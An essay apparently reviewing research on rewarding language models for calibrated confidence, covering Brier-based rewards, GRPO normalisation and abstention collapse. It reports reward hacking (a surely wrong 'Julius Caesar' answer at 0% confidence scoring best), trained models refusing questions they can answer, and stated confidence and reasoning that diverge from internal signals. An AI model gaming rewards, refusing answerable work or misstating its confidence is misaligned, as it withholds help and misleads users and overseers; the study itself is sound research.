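Suppose a historian asks who wrote an unsigned letter, and the best available answer is a name with a 40% chance of being right. The name is a very good lead, because an archivist could check it in an hour by comparing the handwriting. For ten such letters, the historian could expect to identify four of the writers. But with a threshold of 75%, the best response is "I don't know" every time, which gets the same score as having no idea.

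Accuracy-only grading does encourage the forecaster to give the 40% answer, but the historian can't tell it from a 99% answer. Lowering the threshold to 30% has the same problem. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be for the person asking. A lead that takes an hour to check is worth having at much lower odds of being right than a number an engineer will use to design an elevator.

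A high threshold also discourages work on hard questions. With a penalty of 3, the best expected score is zero up to 75% confidence, then rises linearly to 1 point at 100%. Research that raises a forecaster's chance of being right from 10% to 40% therefore adds nothing to the expected score, while going from 75% to 100% adds a full point. Forecasters have no reason to work on a question if none of them can get above 75%.

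Some exams give credit for partial knowledge instead. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that the percentage of students who left at least one question blank was 28.3% lower on average than with penalties for wrong answers. But elimination requires a list of options, which the historian doesn't have.

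A name together with the figure of 40% would be more useful to the historian. A score that combines many thresholds can reward giving such a figure honestly. Letting people express their uncertainty can also change who does well. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which people could divide their answer among several options according to how sure they were, with money at stake, and women scored higher than men.

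## Rewarding an AI system's answer together with its stated confidence

Developers can try to use reinforcement learning to train an AI system to give the historian both a name and an honest confidence of 40%. The system tries many outputs, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The obvious reward subtracts the Brier loss, which here is the squared error of the system's confidence in the name it gives.

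Rewarding a system only for the accuracy of its stated confidence fails badly on open-ended questions. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't replace rain with something easier to predict, the system chooses the answer that its confidence is about. A wrong answer given with zero confidence therefore scores as well as a right answer given with full confidence.

### How a wrong answer can get the best score

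Suppose there is a 30% chance that the most likely candidate wrote the letter. If the system gives that name with 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.21. If it answers "Julius Caesar" with 0% confidence, its reward is 0, the highest possible. The confidence is accurate, since Caesar certainly didn't write the letter, but the answer is useless.

The same thing happens when the system knows a lot. A name with a 99% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.01, which is still worse than the 0 for "Caesar". "Unknown" with 0% confidence also gets 0, because the grader marks it as a wrong answer. The system can learn to give such answers without planning any deception, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

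Adding a fixed reward for each attempt doesn't help here, though it can persuade people to forecast yes-or-no questions. If the developer sets the reward at 0.25 minus the squared error, the sincere answer earns 0.04 on average, while "Julius Caesar", a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence, earns 0.25.

Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, because a wrong answer with an honest confidence is as informative as a right one. "Yes, with 10% confidence" means the same as "no, with 90% confidence". But "Caesar, with 0% confidence" barely helps the historian, because it rules out only one of thousands of possible writers.

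### One point for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a right answer. If the system states a confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². When the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the penalty for misstating the confidence, so the best report is q = p, which gives an honest system an expected score of p². The sincere 30% answer now has an expected score of 0.09, while the answer "Caesar" still scores 0. Since p² rises with p, the system also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

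*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the full Brier score and shows where the extra point comes from. The full Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. A system that gives one name with confidence q has in effect given everyone else 0%. If the name is right, the system loses (1 − q)². If the name is wrong, it loses q² for that name and another 1 for giving the real writer 0%. Adding 1 in both cases produces the reward of Damani and colleagues. Caesar did so well under the simpler reward because that reward left out the loss of 1 for missing the real writer.

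Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions so that the system would often have to guess. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, either on correctness alone or on the combined reward. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The last two columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

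| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question it was trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. That was slightly better than the 24 points for a separate model trained to judge the answers, and much better than the result of ordinary training, which made calibration on these questions worse.

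### Which rewards keep a system trying

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which other rewards, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong answer at stated confidence c, have the same two properties. Stating confidence honestly must give the best expected reward, and an honest system's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right rises.

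The first condition holds if f never falls as confidence rises, and

c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0,

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. In words, when the stated confidence is honest, the gain from raising it slightly if the answer is right exactly balances the loss if the answer is wrong.

The second condition is easier to check than it sounds. The honest expected reward is

G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p),

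and its slope is f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at that confidence. Under any rule that rewards honesty, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. The developer therefore only has to check that a right answer given with 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The squared error alone fails this check, because at 0% confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the extra point for a right answer, both earn 0, so the reward of Damani and colleagues only just passes. If the point were worth b instead of 1, an answer with chance p of being right, and honestly stated confidence, would have an expected reward of p² − (1 − b)p. When b is less than 1, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns more on average than any sincere answer whose chance of being right is below 1 − b.

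No finite bonus is enough for the log score to pass, because a right answer given with 0% confidence scores negative infinity. It can pass if the developer sets a minimum for the stated confidence. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the lowest confidence counted as about 0.5%, so a bonus of about 5.3 points was enough.

### The same reward as an average of penalties

This approach is closely related to the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers sets the confidence threshold for answering at t. A stated confidence of c can represent the system's decisions on all such tests, which are to answer if t is below c and abstain if t is above c.

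Tan and colleagues show that averaging over the thresholds always gives a reward that meets their conditions. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues use. The weights add up to 1, so a system trained on it is in effect taking a test with a randomly chosen penalty. The weight falls from 1.8 at a threshold of 10% to 0.2 at 90%, but the penalty at 90% is 9 points, so confident mistakes still lose many points.

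Unlike a single threshold of 75%, the average gives some reward for the historian's 40% lead. An answer given with an honest confidence of 40% has an expected reward of 0.16, and research that raises the chance of being right from 10% to 40% increases the expected reward by 0.15.

Changing the weights on the thresholds changes the reward. If every threshold counts equally, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). This penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily, since a wrong answer stated at 99% loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.98. It also gives about half as much expected reward for answers that are unlikely to be right, so an answer honestly stated at 10% earns about 0.005 points on average.

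### What small models learned under each reward

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each, on several of these rewards. The table shows the share of right answers from one of them, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on a version of HotpotQA. Easy questions came with both necessary passages, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
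|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows match the theory's prediction. Tan and colleagues also asked two AI judges to count how often another of the models, Qwen 3 (4B), declined to answer. When trained with the squared error or the log score alone, it abstained on 94.5% to 99.9% of questions, depending on the reward, the question set and the judge. Before training, by one judge's count, it abstained on 13% of the HotpotQA questions and 3% of a set of hard maths problems.

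The third and fourth rows are more worrying because a developer could easily miss the problem. Doubling the squared error has the same effect as cutting the bonus to half a point, so giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Other training gains could have kept the overall accuracy looking healthy while the model was giving up on the hardest questions.

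These two flawed rewards mostly did damage where the model's accuracy was low enough that giving up earned more reward than trying to answer. That happens below 50% accuracy for the doubled squared error and below about 65% for the log score. On the hard maths problems, where Qwen 2.5 got 42% right when trained on correctness, both rewards reduced its accuracy to almost nothing. On an easier maths set, where it got 67% right, doubling the squared error made almost no difference. Qwen 3 got 79% of the hard maths problems right under correctness plus log score and almost never abstained. A developer who tested such a reward only on questions the model could usually answer might conclude that it was safe.

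Passing the two conditions does not guarantee good results either. The equal-weight reward passes both, but Qwen 2.5 trained on it got 26% of the hard maths problems right, compared with 41% under correctness minus squared error. The conditions concern which behaviour gets the highest reward in the end. Training may still not reach that behaviour, and a reward that is very small for answers unlikely to be right gives the model little to learn from.

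### Why OpenForecaster needed a second point

Chandak and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained a model called OpenForecaster to predict news events. Many earlier training sets used yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, which a system can answer correctly half the time even with faulty reasoning. The researchers wanted open-ended questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister by 17 July 2025.

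The researchers collected about 248,000 news articles and had one AI model write up to three questions from each. A second model threw out unsuitable questions and removed hints that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained, and most had a person or a place as the answer. The forecasting model, Qwen3-8B, gave one answer to each question and stated its confidence in that answer. Another AI model checked whether the answer matched what had happened.

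They compared three rewards using 207 validation questions drawn from *The Guardian*. The first was correctness alone, which made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had stated 0% confidence every time. The second, which they call "only Brier score", is the reward of Damani and colleagues. Despite its name, it includes a point for correctness, unlike the squared error that made Julius Caesar a winning answer, so an honest system's expected reward is p². The third added another point for a right answer, which raises that expected reward to p + p².

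Under the p² reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. With the second point, that fell to about 4%. Accuracy rose, and the score on the p² scale stayed about the same.

In theory, the p² reward already favours a sincere guess over "Unknown", but the table shows that the advantage is small when the guess is unlikely to be right.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, one point (p²) | Expected reward, two points (p + p²) |
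|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.71 |

At 10%, the second point makes a sincere guess worth eleven times as much. It also makes lucky guesses stand out during training, which compared the reward for each of the model's eight attempts at a question with the average of the eight. Under the p² reward, a right answer stated at 10% earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01, a difference of 0.20. The second point widens the difference to 1.20, so training reinforces the right answer much more strongly. Chandak and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the p² reward discouraged the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions.

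Overconfidence probably made this worse, because a model that starts out overconfident can learn to stop guessing before it learns to state a lower confidence. Under the p² reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats "Unknown" only if the model states a confidence below 20%. If it states 30%, the expected reward is −0.03. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-8B averaged −0.009 on the p² scale before training, so it would have done slightly better by answering "Unknown" to everything. Because it was right 19.3% of the time, the second point would have raised its average to about +0.18.

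The unchanged score on the p² scale is not very surprising, because the improvement that the second point produces barely affects it. Suppose the model guesses on 36% of questions instead of answering "Unknown", and a tenth of these guesses are right. If it states its confidence honestly, its accuracy rises by 3.6 percentage points, but its average score rises by only 0.0036. With only 207 questions, the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, but the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4% is far too large to be chance.

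Tan and colleagues did not test a second point, though it passes their check easily, since a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Their results suggest that the p² reward encourages abstention on some hard questions. By one judge's count, Qwen 3 abstained on 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions before this training, 25% after training on the p² reward, and 6% after training on correctness alone, so the p² reward mostly preserved the existing abstention rate. On the hard maths problems, abstention was only about 1% under either reward. The forecasting model may have abstained more because so many of its questions were long shots.

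### Paying for guesses without paying for overconfidence

The second point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it can't make exaggeration worthwhile. If an answer has a 10% chance of being correct and the system says so, the expected reward is 0.11. If the system says 50% instead, the expected reward falls to −0.05. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the exaggeration (0.4), and it would be the same if a correct answer earned only one point.

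Adding the second point is like adding an ordinary test with no penalty for wrong answers. But the system still has to state its confidence, and the rest of the reward penalises it for misstating that confidence.

A second point for a correct answer makes overconfident guesses more likely to earn a higher reward than "Unknown". With one point, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right earns less on average than "Unknown" once the system claims more than 20% confidence. With two, the guess earns more until the claimed confidence reaches about 43%. A system that hasn't learned to lower its confidence will therefore keep guessing, and the developer has to rely on the squared error to correct the confidence later.

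Increasing the bonus shrinks the share of the reward that depends on confidence. This is a reason not to keep increasing it, even though honesty remains the best policy in theory however large the bonus is. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that favours honesty in theory but punishes most overconfidence only weakly. On the easier maths set, Qwen 2.5 trained on this reward stated a confidence 18 points too high on average, compared with 2 points under the p² reward and 32 points when rewarded for correctness alone.

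Another option is to train a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DCPO that does this. DCPO's designers believed that a combined reward pulls the model in conflicting directions. If the confidence penalty never affects the choice of answer, it can't reward a deliberately wrong one. But Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't necessarily encourage honest confidence.

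For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the ordinary Brier score without any bonus. The system states the probability of "yes", so it can't avoid a penalty by choosing a different answer, and if it says 0% when the event is likely, it can expect a heavy penalty. They added about 2,000 such questions from Metaculus to the training data because training on open-ended questions alone had not improved the model's yes-or-no forecasts.

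On 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025, the finished OpenForecaster scored better on the p² scale than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters, though some larger models gave more right answers. This shows that the whole training method worked, but the questions and news articles may explain much of its success. Only the comparison of the three rewards isolates the effect of the second point.

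### What readers have to do with the number

A system trained with the second point answers almost every question, and most of its low-confidence answers are wrong. That suits the historian, who can check even an answer given with 10% confidence. But it is dangerous for someone who reads the name and ignores the stated confidence, because they lose the warning that "Unknown" would have given them.

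Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". Readers can use different cut-offs without the developer having to train a separate system for each. An engineer might see only answers above 99%, while an archivist sees everything. But showing only one answer hides useful information. If the system gives one writer a 40% chance of being the author and another 35%, a historian would want both names. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster should ideally report all its plausible guesses, but they leave this for future work.

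All of this relies on the stated confidence being accurate, which training doesn't guarantee. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another forecasting model trained from Qwen3-8B on the same collection of news questions. Its stated confidence was too high at every level of randomness they tried when generating answers. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so its internal activity contained better information about its reliability than its stated confidence did. The same was true of two models from another family.

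This result shows that training a forecasting model on tens of thousands of resolved questions doesn't guarantee that events it gives a 70% chance will happen about 70% of the time. It doesn't show that the second point causes overconfidence, because Eternis-Forecaster is a different model from OpenForecaster.

Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article that strongly influenced a forecast, in 23% of cases the forecast changed with no corresponding change in the written reasoning. In a larger version of the model, they could recover most of the final answers, and the confidence, before the model had written any reasoning. This casts some doubt on one explanation Damani and colleagues offered for their results, that writing out its reasoning about uncertainty helps a model judge its own confidence. A better check on a stated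 70% is how often the system's earlier 70% answers to similar questions were right.

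## What reinforcement learning does with a penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain too little after training, even when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Several research groups have tried training models with such a penalty, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. Some of these models stopped answering almost all questions, including ones they could get right more than 90% of the time.

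Reinforcement learning makes many small changes to a model, and each change also affects how the model treats other questions, whereas a rational agent works out the best response to a rule and adopts it.

### Learning from groups of answers

Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO, or a close relative of it. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often eight.
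2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the group's spread (the standard deviation of its rewards).
4. Training makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the penalty is 3, and of the eight answers, two are right, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is −1.25. The right answers are 2.25 above the average, the "I don't know" answers are 1.25 above it, and the wrong answers are 1.75 below it. Training therefore reinforces the right answers and "I don't know".

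If all eight answers are "I don't know", every reward is 0, no answer is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model abstains 99% of the time on a question, about 92% of its groups of eight are all abstentions. Even if the model can answer correctly, training can seldom reinforce the correct answer.

Developers usually also add a penalty for drifting away from the original model (the KL penalty), which many assume will stop the model from changing too drastically.

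### How abstaining spreads to questions the model can answer

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why that assumption can fail. Suppose four-fifths of a model's training questions are hard, and it has a 25% chance of getting each one right. The rest are easy, and its chance is 95%. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts out answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, so it can also improve a great deal by answering nothing.

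If the model had a separate setting for each question, training would turn down only the settings for the hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that the model would not collapse. But a real model uses much of the same machinery to decide whether to answer different questions, so making it more reluctant to answer hard questions also makes it more reluctant to answer easy ones. In this example, the hard questions' total push towards abstaining is at first about 17 times as strong as the easy questions' push towards answering.

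Once the model has become too reluctant, the easy questions and the KL penalty ought to pull it back. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). Training changes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [expected gain from answering − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the original model's log-odds and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor in front multiplies both forces. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. So the less the model answers, the weaker both pulls back towards answering become.

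A developer watching the average reward might not notice anything wrong, because the reward rises from −2.4 towards 0 as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a mix of 80% hard questions, which it got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right.

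They then repeated the runs without the rewards from the hard questions. The median stayed at 100%, so those rewards had caused the collapse.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to 100% before step 8,000. The average recovered only to 65%, so the model still declined to answer many questions it could answer. The theory allows for such late recoveries, but few developers would keep paying for thousands of training steps in the hope of one.

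These experiments show that the collapse can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested only one family of models. They also gave the model an explicit choice between answering and refusing, and a model that can refuse in its own words might behave differently.

### How a penalty of 9 can turn into a penalty of 1

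Another problem is that standard GRPO divides by the group's spread, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose seven of the eight responses say "I don't know" and one gives an answer. After subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, the reward for that answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The −2.65 is the same whether the penalty was 1, 9 or 100, because a larger penalty increases the spread by the same factor.

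Training therefore treats right and wrong answers as equal and opposite, and favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set the penalty at 9 to get a threshold of 90%.

This happens only when answers are rare. When most of the eight responses are answers, a high penalty still pushes the model towards abstaining on a question it gets right 60% of the time. Once it answers less than about one time in eight, the push reverses. Che and colleagues calculate that, if each question had its own setting, the model would end up answering such questions roughly once per group. How often it answered them would then depend on the group size the developer chose, which has nothing to do with how bad a mistake is.

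Training a tiny add-on with four adjustable numbers confirmed these calculations. The add-on decided whether to answer, while the language model stayed fixed. When answers were rare, changing the penalty didn't affect the direction or strength of training. Developers can avoid this problem by subtracting the average reward without dividing by the spread of rewards. That doesn't prevent abstention on hard questions from carrying over to easy ones, which happened in full training runs that didn't divide by the spread.

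### The same division distorts probabilities

Dividing by the spread can also remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model gives three forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is the negative of the Brier loss. The table shows how strongly training would reinforce each forecast on average.

| Forecast | Average subtracted | Also divided by the spread |
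|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 80% | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 90% | −0.003 | +0.64 |

Dividing by the spread of the losses makes training reinforce the exaggerated forecast most, instead of the honest one. The losses are closer together if the event happens, so the division gives that outcome too much weight. The standardised Brier score can reward exaggeration for the same reason. When the forecasts in a group are close together, training with the division works much like the linear rule.

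Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend this analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In very large groups, training with the division aims at probabilities proportional to

(true probability of the outcome) / (spread of the scores if that outcome happens).

In the example above, this gives 94% instead of 80%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or move probability from one outcome to another.

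Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained AlphaBet, a forecasting agent that searches for news articles, reads them and gives a probability for each outcome. On one benchmark, training improved the underlying model's Brier loss, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions on which its favoured outcome happened from 41.6% to 50.5%. Those gains come from the whole method, not just from leaving out the division. In a separate comparison, restoring the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the favoured outcome was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage.

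### A race between improving and giving up

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use a model's accuracy before training to predict how large a penalty for errors will make it stop answering. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on primary-school maths problems, where it was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this break-even point, without dividing by the group's spread.

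| Penalty | Multiple of break-even | Threshold | Runs | "I don't know" on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. As the penalty rose, it went from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing, largely regardless of how likely it was to be right on each problem. A rational agent would abstain gradually more, starting with the problems it found hardest. At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At penalties below break-even, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of being right was below the threshold.

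The run at 1.25 times break-even avoided the expected collapse. Answering lost points at first, but the model's accuracy when it answered rose past the 75% threshold within 40 steps, and answering then gained points. Most of this rise seems to be real improvement, because accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. At four times break-even, accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering before step 80.

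Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, and they tested the idea more directly with logic puzzles. A model could get a fixed reward by claiming without proof that a conclusion followed from some rules, or try for an uncertain reward by showing that it didn't. In half the runs, a checker rewarded the second kind of answer only if it was valid. In the other half, a lottery rewarded such answers at random, as often as the starting model's answers would have been valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. Among nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, honest answers survived in five runs with a checker and none with a lottery.

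This suggests giving a model time to improve before applying a harsh rule. In the logic puzzles, a model first trained under more generous rewards stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained at that level from the start. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it only once the model's accuracy is above the new threshold. The maths experiments didn't test this, and they used only one small model and one or two runs at each penalty, so they can't show exactly where the switch occurs.

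### Rewards that keep "I don't know" as an option

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues reported fewer hallucinations without excessive abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, got a worse result when they used this reward to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions people had typed into Google. When each training step used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. Larger batches reduced the early fall in accuracy.

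Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. In these groups, "I don't know" always scores above average. If the program also divides by the spread of the group's scores, a smaller penalty doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining.

Their own method, KARL, sets the reward according to whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and "I don't know" earn −1. If none is, "I don't know" earns +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions instead use a reward for right answers only, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

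The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show what each version would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Training reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 | −127 |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +13 | −75 |
| TruthRL's | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23 | 0 |
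| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26 | −7 |

KARL is better than TruthRL's reward when the penalty for an error is at most 1.5, and worse when the penalty is higher. This makes sense because KARL discourages abstaining on any question that the model gets right at least once in a group of answers. If groups have eight answers, a model with only a 10% chance of getting a question right will do so at least once in 57% of groups. KARL therefore suits a user who wants more answers, but it has no penalty that a developer could raise for a user who needs more caution.

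Gao and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem. When every question in the first stage used the plain reward for right answers, the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether. The second stage couldn't restore this behavior because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep TruthRL's reward but adjust how strongly training reinforces "I don't know". They strengthen it by 1 if none of the attempts in a group is right, and weaken it by 1 if all are right. They do this after dividing by the spread, so it doesn't alter the push on right and wrong answers. The benefit looks small. TIAR's abstentions were better than TruthRL's on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, about what chance would produce, and each result comes from a single training run. TIAR also can't get a model to answer again once it abstains on every question, because it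 estimates difficulty from the attempts in the group.

*Abstain-R1* by Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) avoids the trap by labelling questions in advance as answerable or not. A request for the value of x² + y, for example, is unanswerable without information about y. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. About 70% of the training questions are answerable, so a model that always abstained would average at most −0.4, while one that always answered would average at least 0.

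Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model became much better at recognising unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones. But this reward doesn't encourage a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer to an answerable question. The question of who wrote the historian's unsigned letter has an answer, so a wrong name would earn 0 and "I don't know" would lose a point.

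The results for TruthRL's reward conflict less than they seem to. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and dividing by the spread can't change the penalty. Whether the model collapses should then depend mostly on whether it gets more than half of its attempts right. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama got 41% of its attempts right before training, and the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 34%. Both were below the threshold. After training with TruthRL's reward, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and Llama on 54%.

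Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL and TIAR succeeded because their training questions were carefully selected or came with documents to consult, which could keep accuracy above 50%. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, but that would have been long enough for the kind of collapse that took ten steps elsewhere. A direct test would change only the proportion of hard questions in TruthRL's training.

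### Answering every question during training

Che and colleagues recommend removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold only when people use the system. Their experiments use the same reward as OpenForecaster, p + p², apart from a constant.

This avoids the fading incentive that causes the collapse. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected reward changes with c at the rate 2(p − c). A model that reports 0% confidence on a question it gets right 90% of the time still has a strong incentive to raise its confidence. No other factor shrinks that incentive, because the model keeps answering and the grader keeps checking.

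The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. With the threshold at 82%, the share of easy questions it would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single run with the larger model, the share of easy questions it would answer reached 98%.

Even after training, the smaller model would therefore decline about a fifth of the questions it could nearly always answer. Che and colleagues attribute this to their use of a simple add-on that estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity. They haven't shown that the method works as well when the model states its confidence in words.

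The penalty for misstated confidence has to cover the whole range, including confidences below the threshold, even though the system won't show those answers. In simulations, ignoring differences below the threshold brought the problem back. With a threshold of 75%, the learned confidence got stuck at 74.99% because there was no reward for moving it any lower.

### Choosing the training questions

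Developers can also keep hard questions useful by choosing which ones to include. Suppose the model answers each question eight times and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, 99% of the groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, so training can compare the two. The figure falls to 57% at a 10% chance and 8% at a 1% chance. It is also 8% at a 99% chance, so very easy questions are as uninformative as very hard ones.

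It therefore makes sense to test the model first and train it mostly on questions it sometimes gets right. The developer should repeat the test during training, because a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly today may have a 20% chance next month. Dropping the hardest questions permanently would leave the model without practice on them just as it became able to learn from them.

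DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards any group in which all the rewards are equal and samples more questions until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this filtering doesn't prevent abstention collapse. It makes each training step more informative but needs more answers per step, and for a given number of answers the expected push towards abstaining is exactly the same as without it.

A high penalty also works poorly for questions of medium difficulty. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, answering loses points on average whenever the penalty is above 1, which is the condition for the collapse. A plain reward for right answers or a reward that includes confidence suits these questions better. If the reward includes confidence, the developer should still add some very easy and very hard questions, or the model will get no practice at giving confidence levels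 like 98% or 2%.

Forecasting questions need more care, because a wrong forecast doesn't show that a question was hard. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance of happening, and the model predicts that all ten will, but two don't. If the developer drops those two because the model always got them wrong, only events that happened remain, and the model gets the best score by forecasting 100% instead of 80%. The developer has in effect weighted the questions by their outcomes. The developer can avoid this by selecting questions using the model's forecast or a market price from before the outcome was known.

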